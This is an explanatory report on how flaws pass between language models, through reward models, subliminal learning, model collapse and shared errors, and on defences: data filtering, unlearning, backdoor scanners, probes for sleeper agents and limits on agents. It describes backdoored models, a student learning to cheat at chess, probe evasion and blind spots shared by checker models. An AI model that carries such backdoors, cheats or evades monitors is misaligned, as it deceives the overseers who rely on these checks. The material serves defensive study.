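A value inherited by the reward model matters because preference training multiplies the starting model's odds of giving one answer over another by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards. Suppose a model is twice as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and its reward model scores "freedom" 0.1 higher. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight *b* of 0.1, training raises the odds from 2:1 to about 5.4:1. With the same reward model, a model from another family that started with even odds would end at about 2.7:1, acquiring a preference from a corpus it was not trained on. The penalty limits this change but can't correct the reward. Christian and colleagues measured reward scores, mostly for single words, so the size of the effect on a finished chatbot has to be inferred.

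### Traits passed through unrelated data

In distillation, a student model can copy its teacher's visible mistakes, which a developer can try to filter out. Filtering is less effective against subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the same original model on the rest. This student also came to prefer owls.

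Cloud and colleagues explained this with an argument about gradients, which Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, develop further. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. One step of training the student to match that output moves its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying the two movements shows whether they point the same way:

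$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{T}J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If Δ was a single gradient step on some task, then to a first approximation, the student's step can't make the student worse at that task.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, *w₁* and *w₂*, and does better at its task as *w₁* + *w₂* rises. Training raises both of the teacher's weights by 0.1, which also raises an unrelated output, 2*w₁* − *w₂*, by 0.1. One step of training the student to match this output, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the student's weights by +0.02 and −0.01. Although the second weight fell, the sum rose by 0.01, so the student improved at the task without being trained on it.

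This guarantee does not hold if the two models start with different weights. The gap between their outputs then mostly reflects the different starting points, and each model has its own *J*, so the product is no longer a square. Even when the models start with the same weights, the exact result covers only one small step. Li and colleagues also tested their theory on digit recognition, not on language models.

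Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers the explanation that a prompt about loving an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar direction from the numbers the teacher generates. That direction's effect on the numbers is specific to that model's internals, so a different model would not be expected to link the same numbers to the same animal.

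Later work found that some transfer is possible without a common starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia models that differed in their random weights before pre-training, in the order of their pre-training data, or in both. They compared students of biased teachers with control students:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
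|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect occurred between different models but was usually tiny, and the strongest cases often came after long training that also damaged the student's general command of language. Transfer was more consistent, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a method developers increasingly use. But those probabilities cover animal names, so the signal is less hidden than in a list of numbers.

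Researchers also disagreed about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set (LoRA). It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a chat. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, which named ChatGPT, but in 0.9% with a prompt that named Qwen.

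Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each method. After 25,800 examples, a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could also pass on the preference, but needed orders of magnitude more data. A company that uses LoRA to save money may therefore be more exposed to this transfer than one that trains the whole model.

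The effect extends beyond favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a female name and for none with a male name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess. Its student, also trained through numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than its text.

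Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, but such a student already has any flaws the base acquired in pre-training. The added risk therefore comes mainly from flaws the teacher picked up later, such as a backdoor from a poisoned fine-tuning set. If the student has a different base, flaws more plausibly pass through faint traces in ordinary text. Feng and colleagues describe "phantom transfer", in which a teacher biased towards, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions and a filter removes every answer that refers to the country. A student from another model family can still pick up the bias from the remaining answers, apparently because they contain subtle hints that a careful reader can often spot.

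### Model collapse

Model-written text also ends up on the web, where crawlers collect it for new corpora. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that when each model trains on text from the one before, rare content disappears first, and eventually the output loses most of its variety. They call this model collapse.

Suppose one document in a corpus of 1,000 mentions a rare disease. A model learns the corpus perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning the disease. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case a model trained only on those documents would know nothing about the disease. If each new model is trained only on the previous model's documents, the disease has vanished in about 73% of cases after five rounds and 84% after ten.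 In the other 16%, it has about six mentions on average. The same odds apply to a rare falsehood, so model collapse can remove a flaw or spread it.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text generated by its predecessor. Perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data. When they kept a random 10% of it, the model became only slightly worse.

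Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text usually joins old text on the web instead of replacing it. They pre-trained series of small language models on children's stories. Error rose from one generation to the next when they replaced the earlier data with each model's output, but stayed level or fell when they kept the earlier data and added the output. In an image experiment, error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when it was replaced.

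They also proved a result for linear regression. If *E₁* is the first model's error, the *n*th model's error is

$$E_n = n\,E_1 \ \text{ if data is replaced,} \qquad E_n = \left(1+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n^2}\right)E_1 < 1.645\,E_1 \ \text{ if it accumulates.}$$

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing real and synthetic data doesn't solve the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two results are compatible, because an error capped at 1.645 times the original can still be well above it. Part of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. They conclude that the most alarming predictions depend on developers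 throwing away their old data, but that the loss of rare content is a real threat.

Keeping the original data does not remove flaws that were already in it. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, the *n*th model's estimate is off by

$$e_1 + \frac{e_2}{2} + \frac{e_3}{3} + \dots + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

where *eᵢ* is the error that enters with the data of round *i*. Their limit of 1.645 assumes that these errors are random and tend to cancel. If the original human text has a consistent slant of one unit and later rounds add only random error, the average slant stays at one unit in every generation. If every round adds another unit in the same direction, the total reaches 2.93 after ten rounds and keeps growing. Only new text without the slant would reduce it.

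### How often models make the same mistakes

If models inherit flaws from one another and from the same web pages, they should often be wrong in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

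On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. Pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, so a common base explains only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Shared web text could explain much of the rest, but so could the questions themselves, since some wrong options seem right to almost anyone and answer keys contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one on which they all chose the same wrong answer. The models may all have learned the same falsehood, or the answer key may be wrong.

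*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations are partly a result of defining error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under this definition, two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned nothing in common. Isolating the effect of shared data would require otherwise identical models trained on different corpora. Even separate corpora may contain the same errors, as Ceron and colleagues found for political leanings.

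Shared mistakes weaken a common safeguard, which is to have one model check another. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to study 15 open models, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If both models accept 20% of false claims, then by the formula that difference lowers the share accepted by both only from 9.8% to 8.2%. The measured shares were 9.8% and 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

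Better accuracy helps more, since halving both error rates to 10% would cut the shared errors to 4.2% even at the higher correlation. Adding checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

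## Removing an inherited flaw

Having a second model check the first is a poor substitute for removing the flaw, because the two often share the same mistakes. The developer of a foundation model can remove the flaw from the corpus before training or from the weights afterwards. A company that only adapts the model does not control the corpus and can seldom afford to retrain, so it has to rely on fine-tuning, testing and limits on what its product can do.

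### Filtering the corpus

Removing a flaw from the training data is the surest way to keep it out of the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using hazardous knowledge rather than errors. They pre-trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter first checked each document for a list of technical terms. It kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the corpus, without further review. A small classifier could then read the rest and decide which to remove, and the whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms.

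A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge by picking the longest answer. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

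The filtered models also largely resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about the missing subject. For comparison, the team tried circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but did not teach the filtered models the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not very much, but they expect good data to be the harder thing to obtain, since the test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make.

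Filtering failed when the prompt contained the relevant information. The filtered models answered well when each of 1,000 questions came with a relevant abstract. An agent with web search could therefore find much of what the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences held up when the models were both retrained and given relevant text in the prompt.

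Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a technical fact is precise and comes from a few documents, so a model that never saw them cannot easily reconstruct it. Rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests needs no particular information, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. They tested another team's models, pre-trained without toxic text, and found that these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Tice and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since removing text about AI improved the finished chatbot much less than adding good examples did.

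False facts are harder to filter than hazardous ones because they concern subjects the developer wants to keep. Removing everything about vaccines would remove the truth along with the misinformation, so the filter would have to judge each claim. Alber and colleagues' medical screen judges the claims in a model's answers, but only those its database covers. Tendencies can also get past a filter designed to catch them. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

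### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose a particular ability. One common method, gradient difference, minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{retain}(\theta) - L_{forget}(\theta)$$

where each *L* is the model's prediction error on a set of examples. The minus sign makes the model worse on the "forget" examples while the first term protects everything else. Other methods train the model to guess at random on the forget examples, or push its internal activity there in a random direction.

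Researchers test whether such training erases an ability or only hides it by retraining the model on the forget examples and measuring how quickly the ability returns. Lee, Foote and colleagues ran this test under ideal conditions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a twin on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the twin's output on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they retrained both on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the twin learned it.

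No test of the model's answers would have revealed the difference, which is the same problem Jain and colleagues found with plot twists. Imitating the twin probably required only a small change to the weights, which still encoded knowledge of Korean. A network that started from random weights had no such knowledge, and imitating the same twin didn't require any, so it learned Korean about as slowly as the twin did.

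A developer doesn't have an otherwise identical model without the flaw to imitate, but Lee and colleagues found that an unlearned model can take its place. They applied a standard unlearning method, then trained a fresh network to imitate the result, a process called distillation. The fresh network relearned the unwanted ability far more slowly than the unlearned model did. The outcome depends on how well the unlearning worked. In an arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method left the model with only 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep, and distillation helped less.

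Training a fresh network is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation. The starting point for the repair is

$$\theta_{start} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{unlearned} + \alpha\beta N$$

where *N* is random noise, *β* sets its strength and *α* sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher *α* made removal last longer but required more training. At the strongest setting, removal was about as lasting as training from scratch on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data. If that ratio held for Olmo 3 Think 32B, which cost about $2.75 million to train, removal would cost between $1.65 million and $2.2 million.

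These models had about 100 million weights. When the team tried a version that needed less compute on Google's Gemma 2 2B, removal again lasted longer, but the model's general knowledge score fell by almost 5%. The team attributes this drop to the short repair, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original corpus.

All of these methods need examples of what to forget. Distillation might also keep an unknown backdoor out of the student, since the teacher behaves normally on text without the trigger. Lee and colleagues did not test this. It would probably fail if the developer reused the poisoned corpus, because the student would then learn the teacher's response to the trigger.

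Anthropic's *Beyond Data Filtering* describes another approach, in which a developer confines dangerous knowledge to certain weights during training so that it can delete those weights later. This too requires the developer to decide in advance what it may want to remove.

### Fine-tuning against a known flaw

Fine-tuning is much cheaper, and it can be enough when the new examples directly contradict the flaw. This worked for Wang and Russakovsky, who added photographs that contradicted a gender bias, and for Sanderson and colleagues, who used safety preferences to counter a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. The examples also have to be varied, or fine-tuning may correct only the model's direct answers, as happened with some of Tian and Rizoiu's models.

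A developer can write such examples only for flaws it knows about. Suppose a model has learned a million facts, 1,000 of them false. Checking 10,000 facts at random would find about 10 of the errors, and correcting those would do little for the other 990 unless the network happened to treat them as similar. If the flaw is a secret trigger, the developer cannot write the examples at all, because it does not know which inputs to include.

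Latent adversarial training partly avoids this problem. The developer alters the model's internal activity until the model behaves badly, rather than searching for a prompt that causes the bad behaviour, and then trains the model to behave well despite the alteration. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version removed backdoors more effectively when the developer did not know the trigger. The developer still has to specify the bad behaviour.

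A model can also pass tests on the known cases and still have the flaw, as Kutasov and colleagues found with the blackmail test. A developer should therefore keep some different kinds of cases out of the training data and test the model on those.

### Tracing an answer to its source

If a model gives a strange answer, its developer may want to find the documents that caused it and remove them. A text search is the simplest way to start if the training corpus is public. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in the Olmo models' training data that match parts of an answer word for word. A match shows only that the model could have learned the claim from that passage.

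Influence functions, a method from statistics, address the causal question. They estimate how much the model's error on a query *q* would change if the developer had left out one training example *z*:

$$\Delta L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{T} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, the two gradients measure how each error changes with the weights, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. The estimate is large when the query and the example depend on the same weights, much as in Ren and Sutherland's account of fine-tuning. For a model with billions of weights, *H* is too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

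Both methods start from an answer that someone already finds suspicious. Text search would also miss planted behaviour like the secret responses in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiment.

### Scanning a model for triggers

Several teams have tried to find backdoors without knowing what to look for. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rely on the fact that models with a backdoor often memorise the examples that planted it. Their scanner gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples 510 continuations, which often include those examples and the trigger they contain. It collects strings that recur and looks for ones that make the output unusually predictable and unlike the model's normal answers. It also checks whether the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, it tests the ten best candidates.

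The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a low rate matters because few published models are likely to have a backdoor. If 100 out of 100,000 models had one, and the scanner found 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones. About 8% of its alarms would be real.

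All 47 of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the scanner may do worse on ones from pre-training. In the fine-tuning data, the marker for a user's turn came just before the planted examples, so it is a natural cue for recalling them. A poisoned web page contains no such marker, and later clean chat training would have taught the model to follow the marker with ordinary requests. Memorisation isn't certain even after fine-tuning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the idea on one of their own backdoored models, and only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

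Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean one. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. For eight backdoors, prompts with the trigger stood out from ordinary ones by 7 to 205 standard deviations. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to test it, and prompts merely related to it stood out by only 0.5 to 33 standard deviations. The method also requires a model known to be clean. If both models had learned the same backdoor from the same web pages, they might not differ on the trigger.

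Scanners that examine how fine-tuning changed the weights have a similar limit. They would presumably miss a backdoor inherited from the base model, because it was there before fine-tuning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that such a scanner detected every backdoor in its experiments. At first, the scanner also flagged two of six clean models when some had trained at a different learning rate, but rescaling the weight changes removed those false alarms.

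In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights to compare detection methods, assuming the defender knows which behaviour to look for. The best method tried about 24,000 candidate strings and ranked them by how often each produced that behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings. But the team had put the trigger among the candidates, so the test shows that a defender can recognise a trigger but doesn't show that they would think of it. In one model, 97% of the random strings also produced the behaviour, so the trigger's first place was meaningless.

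Customers who can only send prompts to a model have the weakest tools. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts and waiting for a trigger to appear. Across six models, this worked in 2.16% of rounds, with false alarms in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. If rounds were independent and these rates were constant, 100 rounds would find a backdoor 89% of the time and wrongly flag a clean model 16% of the time. In practice the rates varied greatly, and the method never found the backdoor in Gemma 3.

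Finding the mechanism inside the network does not guarantee that a developer can remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found some internal features that identified a trigger almost perfectly but did not control the response to it, although switching off certain other features suppressed the response. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, compliance with harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their general knowledge score. After the team deleted 90% of the network, a backdoor that made answers negative appeared more often than before, and general knowledge fell to the level of guessing.

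### Limiting what an agent can do

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends combining its scanner with other defences, including monitoring the model in use. One way to monitor a model is to watch its internal activity. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic trained probes on simple contrasts, such as answering yes or no to "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probes almost perfectly separated prompts on which a backdoored model would misbehave from other prompts, although their training contained nothing about the trigger. That result comes from models with deliberately planted backdoors, and an attacker who knew about the probes might train a model to evade them.

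A company can also limit the damage without detecting the backdoor. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, another model judged that 98.5% of the download commands set off by the file-path trigger would have worked as written. These commands would fail in an isolated environment that can connect only to approved addresses, whatever the trigger and however the backdoor got into the weights.

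Such limits do little about flaws in the agent's intended work. A coding agent that is allowed to write code can write insecure code, and a medical assistant needs no special permission to give a wrong dose. These products need checks on their output, such as security tests or expert review.

Asking a person to confirm risky actions works best for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as deleting data, sending money or publishing code. If an agent produced a malicious command in half of its triggered requests and a reviewer caught 90% of those commands, the agent would carry one out in 5% of triggered requests. But a reviewer who approves hundreds of harmless commands a day is unlikely to stay that alert, and a command that installs software can look routine. Strict permissions reduce the number of commands that need approval, which gives the reviewer a better chance of noticing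 a malicious one.

### What a downstream developer can find out

A company choosing a base model can search the training corpus itself if the model is fully open, as Olmo 3 is. For most other models, it has to rely on what the developer discloses about the corpus.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2, 2026. In the Commission's template, developers are asked to name the large public datasets they used, describe their web crawlers and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content taken.

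A company could use the list to check whether a model's developer had taken a lot of text from a known propaganda site. The summary doesn't list individual pages, so the company couldn't use it to find 250 poisoned documents or a false claim in the comments under a travel article. The Act also requires developers to tell companies that build on their models what type of data they used, where it came from and how they selected it. Most free and open-source models are exempt from this second requirement, but their developers must still publish the summary.

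Firms that modify a model seldom take on these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm generally counts as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, that would mean training on roughly 2 trillion more tokens, about 45 times as many as in its SFT stage. Even above that threshold, the firm has to document only its own changes. A customer who buys a fine-tuned model therefore has to identify its base model and look up the original developer's summary to learn anything about the pre-training data.
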